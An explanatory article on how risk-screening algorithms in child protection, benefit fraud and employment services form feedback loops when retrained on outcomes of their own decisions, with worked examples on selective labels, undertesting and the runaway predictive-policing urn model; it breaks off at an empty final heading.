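# Feedback loops when social service screening algorithms are retrained on the results of their own decisions

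## How a screening algorithm comes to learn from its own decisions

Child protection hotlines, benefit offices and employment services often have more cases than they can look into, so staff screen them, deciding which referrals or claims receive an investigation, a check or a service. Many of these agencies use a statistical model to help staff decide. An agency builds its model from records of past cases and may later retrain it, which means fitting it again on newer records. The newer records include cases that staff decided after seeing the output of an earlier version of the model. If those decisions affected the records used to train the next model, the agency has a feedback loop, and an early mistake can persist or grow through repeated retraining.

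US child welfare agencies appear to close more than half of the referrals they receive (reports alleging that someone has abused or neglected a child) without opening the inquiry that might have shown whether the allegation was true. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), a blog post on the latest federal figures, gives about 4.365 million referrals for fiscal year 2024. Agencies screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017. Families who were screened in received an investigation or a milder "alternative response". Agencies screened out the other referrals, closing them with neither. These figures are estimates, since a few states do not report how many referrals they close.

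### One call, from report to training set

The Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the area around Pittsburgh, runs a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). The county has used it at its child protection hotline since August 2016.

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about a nine-year-old who misses a lot of school and arrives hungry. State law determines the call's category before any model is applied. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) explains that the county must investigate every allegation that falls under the Child Protective Service statutes, while staff have discretion over allegations under the General Protective Service statutes. The teacher's report would most likely be discretionary, as most reports in Pennsylvania are. Child Welfare Monitor counts 176,496 General Protective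 Services reports across the state in 2024, compared with 41,070 Child Protective Services reports.

The call screener takes down the details, checks them with the caller and against official data, and adds the other people in the household. The screener then enters their own ratings of the risk and the immediate danger, and only after that runs the AFST. The software looks up the household in the county's linked databases. Each recorded fact it uses, such as an earlier referral, time in the county jail or behavioural health treatment, is called a predictor. The predictors do not include what the teacher said. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), who built the model, explain in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that the AFST relies entirely on administrative data about the people named in the referral, so it may miss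 an acute incident that the caller has just described.

The model uses the predictors to compute a score from 1 to 20, which is more a rank than a probability. In the original version, each score covered five percent of the distribution of estimated risk, so two families who both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than families who score 6 and 10.

Thresholds turn the score into a recommendation. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes the rules then in force. If a call scores 18 to 20 and at least one child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice and the form defaults to screening the call in. If it scores 1 to 12 and no child under seven lives in the home, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" notice and the form defaults to screening the call out. Supervisors can override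 either default and regularly do so.

Say the household scores 19 and the supervisor lets the default stand. An investigator visits, but neither the investigator nor any later caseworker ever sees the score. The label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict, records whether a judge orders the child's removal from home within the next two years. When analysts next assemble a training set, they can add the household as one row, with its predictors from the day of the call and a label of yes or no. Because the label takes two years to settle, decisions made with one version of the model reach the training data for the next only after a long delay.

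If the same household scores 9 and the supervisor accepts the form's default of screening out, nobody visits. The predictors are still on file, but the county has no investigation that could have led to a removal, so the row has no usable label. The county may still learn something later if someone else calls about the household. Chouldechova and colleagues report that in the six years before the AFST, staff screened out 52% of referrals, and 53% of the children in those referrals were the subject of a new allegation within two years. New allegations give the county a partial view at best, and the team trained and tested its models only on referrals that staff had screened in.

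A label also differs from the harm the agency wants to prevent. Allegheny County's score estimates the likelihood of a court-ordered removal, although the county DHS's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model's builders regard removal as a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Other labels depend even more visibly on what agencies do. In 2024, New Jersey confirmed maltreatment for 1.2 of every 1,000 children and Maine for 15.4, and Child Welfare Monitor doubts that the true rates differ more than tenfold. An alternative response ends without any finding on whether maltreatment took place, so a model trained on confirmed maltreatment would lack a proper label even for some families the agency did contact.

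### The loop in four steps

Stripped of the local detail, the sequence is short:

1. The model computes a score for each new case.
2. Staff, with the score in front of them, select some of the cases.
3. The agency records outcomes mainly for the cases that staff selected.
4. Analysts fit the next model to those records, and its scores go to staff at step 1.

Suppose the first model scores one kind of family too low, perhaps because the county has few records on people who recently moved there. Staff close most calls about these families without investigating, so few of the families get a label, and the analysts who fit the second model have little data that could reveal the mistake. Scores that are too high are easier to catch, because staff investigate and the removals the model predicted don't happen.

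Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, classify this sequence as one of five kinds of feedback loop that can occur in a decision system. They call it the "ML model feedback loop" (ML stands for machine learning) and describe the decision as a gate that lets a case into the data set only when the decision is positive. The same happens in hiring, where an employer learns only about the skills of the people it hired, and in lending, where a bank learns about repayment only from people who got a loan.

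### What must hold for a loop to exist

A feedback loop forms only if the algorithm's scores change decisions, those decisions change the data, and the agency uses the new data for training. Removing any one of these conditions breaks the loop, though other problems may remain.

Scores seem to change decisions in Allegheny County. Allegheny County DHS cites a comparison of investigation rates before and after the AFST was introduced, showing that staff became less likely to investigate the lowest-scoring referrals and more likely to investigate the highest-scoring ones. The county acknowledges that such a comparison proves causation only under strong assumptions. Any influence was limited. Among 11,157 referrals from the early period of use, Chouldechova and colleagues found that supervisors overrode nearly one in four of the "mandatory" screen-ins, that staff investigated more than a quarter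 of referrals at every score level, and that decisions tracked the screeners' own ratings much more closely than the model's.

More recent evidence suggests that scores influence decisions even less. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, the workers said that the algorithm relied too heavily on history and lacked context. If this pattern is common, a feedback loop would operate mostly through decisions about families with very high or very low scores. Staff who depart from the scores also keep the records more varied, because some low-scoring families are still investigated and therefore receive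 a label.

Even if hotline staff ignore the scores, however, the records are still incomplete. Staff were choosing which families to investigate long before there was a model, and their choices left the same kind of gap. When staff do use the scores, the model's own errors also affect which gaps appear in later records.

A decision can change the data by determining whether a case gets a label, as in the call above, or by changing what the label will be. Pagan and colleagues illustrate the second effect with a bank that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If decisions have neither effect, the model still changes as it is retrained on new cases, but it is not learning from its own decisions. Pennsylvania's compulsory investigations come close to this. The county investigates those calls regardless of what anyone thinks of the family, so a score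 cannot determine which of them get a label.

The AFST's developers chose its label with the second route in mind. Call screening staff do not decide on foster placements, so they cannot bring about the outcome the model predicts. If they could influence the label, a high score might nudge them towards confirming the prediction. The county withholds the score from investigators for a related reason, because knowing it could lead them to see what they expect to see. Both precautions protect the content of the label, but a family still has to be screened in before an investigation can lead to a placement.

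If an agency fits a model once and leaves it unchanged for ten years, the records the model helps create never return to it as training data. This particular loop is then absent, though the model may still be badly biased and keep repeating the same mistake. A different loop may remain, because an investigation leaves a record in a family's file, and the unchanged model may use that record as a predictor the next time someone calls about them. A model's decisions can also feed back through the data used to test it, which Pagan and colleagues count alongside the data used to fit it. An agency that checks an old model only against the cases that model selected can therefore be falsely reassured.

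### Three settings

The gate works differently from one service to another, depending mostly on which outcomes an agency would have recorded anyway.

| Setting | Example of a label | Who has a recorded outcome | What distorts the next training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Foster placement within two years | Mainly families whom staff investigated | Families screened out are missing |
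| Benefit fraud | A demand to repay benefits | Claimants whom the agency checked | Unchecked claimants are missing, or count as honest |
| Job-seeker or housing support | Length of unemployment; a later loss of housing | Often everyone on the register | Some people received help and others did not |

An agency rarely finds an unlawful benefit claim without checking for one, so the fraud label depends on a check, much as a foster placement depends on an investigation. But analysts sometimes include claimants who were never checked. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a model of unlawful welfare receipt in which people who received a demand to repay are labelled 1 and everyone else is labelled 0, even though the true status of most people labelled 0 is unknown. The model will therefore treat a group that inspectors have never visited as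 if it had a clean record. In child protection, the comparable families at least appear as missing data.

Employment offices record how long each person stays unemployed, whether or not a caseworker chose that person for support. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses German data to predict how many days a newly registered job-seeker will remain unemployed, capped at 24 months. About 15% of the cases last longer than a year, the legal threshold for long-term unemployment in Germany. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) notes that employment services already hold large administrative data sets, and that better prediction usually requires richer information about each person rather than more cases. Housing programs can also have outcomes for both helped and unhelped tenants if they use court or shelter records that cover both groups.

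The people in the data did not all receive the same help. *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed* (2021) estimates that every training and job-search programme it examined raised employment on average, and that people with a worse work history generally gained more. A risk score is likely to pick out those same people. A short spell of unemployment may therefore mean that someone would have found work anyway, or that a course helped them find it, and a model fitted only to the length of the spell cannot distinguish the two. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) makes a related objection to current practice, arguing that nobody has properly justified using a prediction of long-term unemployment in place of an estimate of how well help would work.

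Both kinds of distortion can feed a loop, but not always in the same direction. In a self-reinforcing loop, decisions based on a model's scores produce data that confirm or enlarge its errors. In a self-weakening loop, successful intervention in high-scoring cases makes similar cases look safe in later data. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, which causes confusion because other writers use the terms to mean good and bad.

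The effect of retraining depends on how an office uses the scores, as two employment services illustrate. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* reports that staff in Flanders use risk scores to decide whom to contact first, starting with the people at highest risk. If the contact helps, they find work sooner, and a model retrained on the results would rate similar people as less in need. Austria's service scored job-seekers on their employment prospects, and Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports that lower scores for women, older people and disabled people reduced their access to support programmes. If that support would have helped, those job-seekers stay unemployed for longer, and retraining on their records would make the low scores look accurate.

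## Why outcomes seen only for investigated cases mislead the next model

The records of hotlines and fraud offices have selective labels, meaning that a case has a label only if an earlier decision selected it.

Let X stand for the recorded facts about a call, D for the decision (1 if staff investigate, 0 if they close the call) and Y for the label (1 if an investigation would find harm, 0 if it would not). Every call has a Y, but the agency learns it only when D = 1. For each new call the agency wants to know P(Y=1 | X), the share of all calls with the same recorded facts that involve harm. A model trained on the agency's records can estimate only P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the share among those calls that staff found worrying enough to investigate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes using the second estimate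 in place of the first as answering the wrong question.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write down the exact size of the gap. For calls with the same recorded facts:

true risk = risk among investigated calls + share not investigated × (risk among calls not investigated − risk among investigated calls)

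Suppose staff investigate 60% of the calls with a certain record and find harm in 12% of those they investigate. They close the other 40% without investigation. If harm is present in 6% of the closed calls, the true risk for all calls with that record is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 6% = 9.6%. If it is present in 20% of them, the true risk is 15.2%. The agency cannot tell which figure is right, because nobody recorded the outcomes of the closed calls.

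The gap disappears if staff investigate everyone, as with Pennsylvania's compulsory investigations. An agency that closes some calls can still get the right answer from the rest if three conditions hold:

- **No hidden information.** Among calls with the same recorded facts, the choice of which to investigate is unrelated to the outcome.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of call has some chance of an investigation, so P(D=1 | X) is above zero for every X.
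- **A flexible model.** The model can fit the rate for each kind of call without forcing all of them into one simple pattern.

The first two conditions are standard in the statistical literature. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) must assume both to derive exactly how well an algorithm could perform. It also requires the chance of selection to stay above a fixed minimum. If the decision-maker may have known more than the records contain, the paper obtains only a range, and only for certain performance measures.

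### Hidden information

In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) define hidden information as facts that affect both the decision and the outcome but are missing from the data, such as a patient's pain that a doctor can see. At a hotline, the obvious candidate is what the caller said, which the AFST does not use.

Suppose 1,000 calls have identical records. In 100 of them the caller mentions something alarming that the record doesn't capture, and 40 of those involve harm. The other 900 include 45 cases of harm, so the true rate is 8.5%. Staff investigate 90 of the alarming calls and 180 of the others, and find 36 + 9 = 45 cases of harm in 270 investigations, a rate of 16.7%, about twice the true rate. Among the 730 calls closed without investigation, the rate is 5.5%. A model trained only on the investigated calls would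 predict 16.7% for every call with this record. More data collected the same way would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 8.5%.

A model trained only on investigated cases may rank families in the wrong order, because hidden information can inflate its risk estimates more for some families than for others. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) explain why in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Some harm leaves no trace in the model's inputs. Among investigated cases, the odds of such harm equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by a/b, where a is the chance of investigation when the harm is present and b is the chance when it is absent. Staff investigate nearly every family with a worrying record, so a/b is close to 1 for those families. They usually need some special reason to investigate a family with a clean record. If a is 0.8 and b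 is 0.1 for families with clean records, the odds go up eightfold, and a true rate of 5% becomes about 30% among those investigated. The model can then rate these families as riskier than families with worrying records.

In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues where 70% of the harmful cases showed no sign in the inputs, this effect was strong enough to reverse the ranking of untested cases. They measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When testing was fully targeted, the AUC among untested cases was 0.38, even though the score was exactly right for the tested ones.

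A similar pattern appears in hospital data. Three models read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and predicted which patients would have a narrowed artery opened or bypassed. The models learned only from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the arteries, and reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 in that group. In 65,854 emergency visits without such a test, their AUCs for serious heart trouble in the next 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478. The difference in outcomes may explain part of the drop.

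Another comparison uses the same patients and outcome for two models. A model trained to detect blocked arteries, which tend to show on an ECG, kept an AUC of 0.709 among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, fell to 0.310. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to selective testing. But the diagnosis counts in their training data imply that no patient had both unstable angina and a heart attack, so every heart attack counted as a negative example of unstable angina. That alone could train a model to give alarming ECGs low scores. The selective testing mechanism is mathematically sound, but it is less certain how much of the hospital result it explains.

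Oregon's child welfare agency faces the same uncertainty with a tool that predicts whether a child's return home from foster care will fail. Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained it on children whom caseworkers had sent home, but the agency intended to use it on children who had been in care for 90 days. Among the children who went home, 7% of returns failed in the lowest-risk tier and 51% in the highest. Yet caseworkers' decisions hardly followed these tiers. Of the children in care at 90 days, 40% in the lowest tier went home within a year, compared with 32% in the highest.

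Purdy and Glass take this as a sign that the tool could greatly improve decisions. But caseworkers may instead have known things the data left out. In that case, a low-tier child they kept in care may face a risk well above 7%. The recorded outcomes fit either explanation.

### Kinds of case that nobody investigates

If staff never investigate some kind of call, P(Y=1 | X, D=1) is undefined for it, because there are no cases to average. The model will still produce a score by extrapolating from other kinds of call. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity, the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled, is rarely reasonable with selective labels, since the cases people find easiest to dismiss never get a label. The law can also prevent labeling. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there are no data on how they would behave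 on release.

Researchers looked for this problem in 83,311 Allegheny County referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). One model predicted whether staff would screen a call in, and another predicted foster placement. The first model could predict few of the screened-out calls with high confidence, so most kinds of call had at least some chance of being investigated. The placement model also gave fairly low scores to the calls that staff were almost certain to screen out.

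Researchers got a different result when they altered the data so that only calls with a predicted screen-in chance above 90% had labels, and made all the other calls harmless. A placement model trained on the remaining labels scored the harmless calls too high. Extrapolating from labeled calls to unlabeled ones can therefore overestimate risk as well as underestimate it.

Disagreement among staff helps preserve positivity, since one screener may investigate a call that another would close, but positivity fails when they all agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose treating such agreement as evidence about the missing outcomes. They warn, however, that it may reflect a shared bias and that the observed data cannot show whether it does. A strict score threshold also produces perfect agreement, whether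 or not the score is right.

### Wrongly high scores get corrected and wrongly low ones do not

Suppose an agency receives two types of call, A and B, and 10% of each involve harm. The agency has 1,000 old cases of each type. By chance, it recorded 120 harms among the A cases and 80 among the B cases, so its model estimates 12% for A and 8% for B. The agency investigates all calls of any type with an estimate of at least 10%. In each round, it receives 1,000 new calls of each type, then retrains the model on all its labels.

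In the first round, staff investigate every A call and find harm in about 100 of them. The new estimate for A is (120 + 100) / 2,000 = 11%. After another round, it is 320 / 3,000, or 10.7%. Staff close every B call, so B gets no new labels and its estimate doesn't change.

| Estimate after | A | B, closed calls left out | B, closed calls counted as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases only | 12% | 8% | 8% |
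| Round 1 | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| Round 2 | 10.7% | 8% | 2.7% |
| Round 3 | 10.5% | 8% | 2% |

The errors for A and B calls started at the same size. Investigations steadily shrink the error for A, but the error for B does not change, and about 100 harmful B calls go unnoticed in every round.

Chance in the old data and a strict threshold are enough to produce this result, even though nobody in the example is biased, no information is hidden, and the model can fit each type separately. An agency with 100 such types should expect about two of them to start with estimates as low as B's by chance alone. The same thing can happen to type A later, because its counts will vary from round to round. If chance ever pushes A's estimate below 10%, staff will stop investigating A and the estimate will stop changing.

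Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove a more general version in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*. Their learner starts from a random sample in which every case has a label, uses a model of the correct form, and keeps retraining on the cases it selects. One kind of case makes up a tenth of the population and shares no features with the rest, so labels from other cases give no information about it. Its true value is above the cutoff by at most 1/√n, where n is the number of such cases in the starting sample and the random noise has a standard deviation of 1. The first estimate then has a fixed chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the learner may never select that kind of case again, and its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

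With 100 such cases in the starting sample, the theorem covers true values up to 0.1 above the cutoff. Each mistake therefore does little harm by itself, but the harm adds up as the mistake is repeated. A kind of case far above the cutoff would usually be safe, because a decent starting sample would put its estimate above the cutoff too.

Real offices are also less strict than this, as the overrides in Allegheny County show. If staff investigated a quarter of the B calls, chosen without regard to risk, they would find about 25 harms per round, and the estimate for B would rise to 8.4% and then 8.7%. The error for B would shrink, but more slowly than the error for A.

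### A model that is too simple

Missing labels can cause a much larger error when the model is rigid. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining just once on selected cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of allowed models permits. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the population they describe, but their example holds even when the population stays the same.

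In the example, 90% of cases have x = −1, the other 10% have x = +1, and every case has the label 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which must lie between 0 and some limit B. It estimates the chance that a case's label is 1 as σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The office selects a case, and so learns its label, only if θx is at least 0.

With every label available, the average prediction loss (cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes) is 0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)). Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 throughout the allowed range, the loss always rises with θ, so the best choice is θ = 0, which gives every case an estimate of 50%.

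If the office starts with any θ above 0, it selects only the cases with x = +1. The loss on those cases is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, B. If B is 5, the model now predicts a probability of 99.3% for label 1 when x = +1 and 0.7% when x = −1, although all the cases have label 1. The average loss over the whole population rises from 0.69 at θ = 0 to 4.51. The next round again selects only cases with x = +1, so θ stays at B.

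The proof depends on a very restricted model with no intercept, the constant that would let both estimates rise together, so the model can raise one estimate only by lowering the other. Even the "right" model estimates 50% where the truth is 100%. The proof also needs the fixed threshold, which keeps every case with x = −1 out of the training data. If staff overrides let in just one in nine of those cases, the labeled cases would be split equally between the two kinds, and retraining would bring θ back to 0. The proposition rules out any general guarantee that retraining on selected cases is safe, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the error in a real agency. It led Valdrighi and colleagues to design a more cautious retraining method.

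### Counting unchecked cases as harmless

The right-hand column of the table for types A and B shows what happens when analysts fill in the missing labels with zeros. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studies this practice in medicine, where researchers often treat untested patients as healthy. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to the much larger untested group. Similarly, analysts who build models of unlawful benefit receipt sometimes label unchecked claimants as receiving benefits lawfully.

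Disparate censorship means one group is tested less often than another, so more of its true labels are missing. If analysts also count untested people as negative, the difference in testing becomes a difference in recorded risk. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the recorded label as the true label multiplied by a testing indicator, which is 1 for tested people and 0 for everyone else. If testing depends only on recorded facts, the recorded rate is the true rate times the testing rate. Suppose 10% of each of two groups have received benefits they weren't entitled to, and an office checks 80% of one group and 40% of the other. The recorded rates will be 8% and 4%. A model trained on those data would direct even more of the checks to the first group.

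Leaving out the untested cases avoids this error. Chang and Wiens show that the rate among tested people equals the true rate if the recorded facts include everything that links testing to the outcome. But they note that sharp testing rules leave parts of the data where almost nobody was tested, which brings back the problem of positivity.

Unequal testing does not always make a model rank one group less accurately than another. Chang and colleagues distinguish unequal testing from undertesting, in which one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. Even undertesting creates no gap in accuracy if the two groups have the same features and the same link between features and risk, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. In simulations where one group had higher risk, the gap grew when that group was undertested. When the lower-risk group was undertested, the difference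 in AUC stayed at 0.01 or less, although the data missed more and more of that group's true cases. A model can therefore rank both groups about equally well even when its data seriously underestimate how common the problem is in one of them.

They also compared testing rates in a Boston hospital's records of 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. This establishes disparate censorship, but it does not establish undertesting because the comparison did not control for patients' risk.

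### When biased selection works in a group's favour

A model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it, an effect that Rambachan and Roth (2020) call bias reversal in *Bias In, Bias Out*. They model police officers who search some pedestrians for contraband and apply a lower threshold of suspicion to African Americans. When the officers are more biased, a model trained on the search results gives African Americans lower risk estimates.

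The same reasoning applies to a hotline. Suppose 900 families from one group have identical records. Once a screener takes the caller's story into account, a third of them have a 5% risk, a third 10% and a third 30%, for an average of 15%. The model's estimate then depends on how readily staff investigate this group:

| Staff investigate families with a risk of | Families investigated | Estimate from investigated families only | Estimate with closed calls counted as harmless |
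|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 300 | 30% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 600 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Any level | 900 | 15% | 15% |

When staff are reluctant to investigate a group, they investigate only the few most worrying families, so the group looks dangerous in the data. When staff are quick to investigate, they include many low-risk families, which lowers the group's estimated risk. The last column shows the opposite effect, because there each extra investigation can only add to the number of recorded harms. Rambachan and Roth prove both patterns and also show that a model trained to predict the staff's decisions reproduces their bias.

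One study simulated this problem using New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. The researchers deleted some search results to imitate officers with different degrees of bias, and hid the officer's stated reason for each stop from the model. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained only on the remaining search results placed fewer of them in the top half of predicted risk. When the model instead counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, it placed more African Americans in the top half as the bias grew.

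Reversal depends on analysts training the model only on selected cases, without correcting for the selection. The decision-makers must have useful hidden information and, apart from random error, rank people sensibly within each group, so that their bias affects only the threshold. Discrimination based on stereotypes could have different results. The model must also include group membership or other predictors that reveal it. Otherwise, the effect can go either way.

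The label must also be free of bias, which is doubtful in child protection. Foster placement depends on later decisions by caseworkers and judges. If they treat the same group more harshly, the extra placements push the group's estimated risk back up.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem covers only one round of training. Suppose staff treated one group of 900 families harshly, investigating at a risk of 10% or more, and investigated a second, otherwise identical group only at 20% or more. The first model estimates a risk of 20% for the first group and 30% for the second. If the office then investigates every family with a score of at least 25%, it visits everyone in the second group and no one in the first. Another 900 calls from the second group reveal 135 harms. Combined with the original 90 harms in 300 investigations, these lower the group's estimate to (90 + 135) / (300 +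 900), or 18.75%. The first group's estimate is still 20%, so after one retraining it has the higher score.

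## How small differences grow when checks follow past findings

In the example of call types A and B, a wrongly low estimate stayed low, but a gap between two groups can also widen by itself. Suppose a benefit office divides its inspectors between two districts according to how many overpayments they found in each last year. The district with more inspectors will produce more findings even if overpayments are equally common in both, and those findings will seem to justify sending more inspectors there again next year.

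The theory of this loop comes from policing. Some police forces have used software that predicts from past crime records where officers should patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, built a mathematical model of what happens when those patrols add to the same records. Its terms translate as follows:

| Policing | Benefit office | Child protection agency |
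|---|---|---|
| Area | A district or type of claimant | A neighbourhood or type of family |
| Patrol | A check on a claim | An investigation |
| True crime rate | Share of claims with an overpayment | Share of families where a child is being harmed |
| Discovered incident | An overpayment that an inspector finds | Harm that an investigator finds |
| Reported incident | A tip-off from the public | A call from a teacher or neighbour |

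A discovered incident is recorded only if someone went to look, whereas reports of incidents come in regardless of where inspectors go. This distinction fits child protection less closely, because a hotline call is only an allegation.

### Drawing balls from an urn

Picture an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B, one for each past finding. The office has one inspector, and each day goes like this:

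1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Red sends the inspector to A, black to B.
2. The inspector finds a problem with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B.
3. If the inspector finds one, the office adds another ball of that area's colour.

The share of red balls is therefore both the office's estimate of A's share of the problems and the chance that the inspector goes to A tomorrow.

If the two true rates are equal, A should end up with half the visits. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share does settle in the long run, but at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 6 red and 4 black, A's long-run share averages 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so one office might end up near 45% and another near 75%. With 600 red and 400 black, the standard deviation is only 1.5 points,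 so the additional starting data makes the result less random but keeps nearly every office close to the initial 60%.

If the true rates differ at all, the share of visits going to the area with the higher rate tends to 100% with probability 1, as Ensign and colleagues prove. Let x be the share of red balls. The chance that the next ball added is red is xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B). With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B and an even start, that chance is 47.6%, which is also A's correct share of the problems. But once 47.6% of the balls are red, the chance that the next one is red falls to 45.2%, because A now has both fewer visits and fewer findings per visit.

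That result describes a limit, and the urn can take a very long time to approach it. If we ignore chance, the number of black balls has to grow ninefold before A's share falls from 50% to 45%, and 31-billion-fold before it falls to 10%. With rates of 10% and 20%, A's share falls to 10% after an 81-fold increase.

The mix of balls in the urn changes slowly because every ball stays in it forever. Real systems often use only recent records, so the researchers' experiments also give each ball a small chance of disappearing after every round. If this keeps the urn at about 100 balls, A's share in the 10% and 11% case falls from 50% to 10% after roughly 22,000 checks. An office that discards old findings is therefore more exposed to this loop than one that keeps them.

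### Adding reports from the public

Most agencies also hear from the public. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which visits discover problems, r_A and r_B the rates at which the public reports them, and w_d and w_r the weights the office gives to the two sources, adding up to 1. If x is the share of visits to A, each round adds on average:

- to A: w_d d_A x + w_r r_A
- to B: w_d d_B (1 − x) + w_r r_B

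The share stops moving when A's part of the additions equals the share A already has:

w_d d_A x + w_r r_A = x [w_d d_A x + w_d d_B (1 − x) + w_r (r_A + r_B)]

If the true rates are 10% and 20%, discoveries and reports both match them, and the two sources have equal weight, the equation becomes 0.05x + 0.05 = x(0.25 − 0.05x), which simplifies to x² − 4x + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, or about 27%. A therefore has a third of the problems but gets about 27% of the visits, which is too low but well above zero.

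For any case where B has the higher discovery rate, the general solution is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

where s is A's share of reported incidents and κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / [w_d(d_B − d_A)]. The larger κ is, the closer x comes to s. Reports therefore help most when they carry a lot of weight or when the two areas are similar:

| Weight on public reports | A's long-run share, rates 10% and 20% | A's long-run share, rates 10% and 11% |
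|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 37.6% |
| 25% | 18.4% | 44.1% |
| 50% | 26.8% | 46.4% |
| 75% | 31.0% | 47.2% |
| 100% (correct share) | 33.3% | 47.6% |

Giving even modest weight to reports reduces the dramatic result for 10% and 11% to a small error. Ensign and colleagues emphasize the left-hand case more, arguing that predictions are worth having only when areas differ, which is where the distortion persists.

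All of this assumes that the public reports problems in proportion to their true frequency. If the public makes the same number of reports about each area, the first case settles at 42% for A instead of 27%, so A gets too many visits.

### Correcting the inputs

Ensign and colleagues' remedy changes the data that goes into the prediction software, but not the software itself. When the inspector finds a problem, the office draws a second ball and records the finding only if that ball's colour differs from the first. If 90% of the balls are red, the office discards 90% of its findings from A and 10% of its findings from B.

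Suppose both areas have a true rate of 10%, and the office makes 900 checks in A and 100 in B. Inspectors find 90 problems in A and 10 in B, so the raw counts make A look nine times as bad. After the filter, about 9 findings remain from each. In general, the chance of adding a red ball in any round is x × λ_A × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the current share of visits. (Reweighting achieves the same thing by counting each finding in inverse proportion to the chance of a check, without discarding any.)

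Reports need no filter, because they don't depend on where the inspector went. In the case of 10% and 20%, filtering only the discoveries makes A's share settle at exactly one third. Ensign and colleagues add a second adjustment, which gives full weight to reports from the area that nobody visited that day. Under their assumptions, either change is enough on its own. Using both, as the paper describes, overshoots slightly and gives A about 37%.

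The researchers tested the correction on areas of Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls, the runner-up with 379 and a randomly chosen area with 7. Estimated drug use was much more even, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Based on these estimates, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random area. When updated only with discovered incidents, the uncorrected urn moved towards sending every patrol to the top area. Adding equally weighted reports reduced the error, and the correction brought both pairs close to the right shares. The correction also helped PredPol, a commercial policing program, although its predictions remained noisy.

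This remedy has two conditions that an agency may not meet. Every area must keep some chance of a visit, because filtering the findings cannot replace those that were never made, and checks must be equally good at finding problems everywhere. If inspectors catch 80% of overpayments in one district and 40% in the other, the corrected urn will treat the first district's overpayment rate as twice the second's even when the true rates are equal.

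### Simulations of the policing loop

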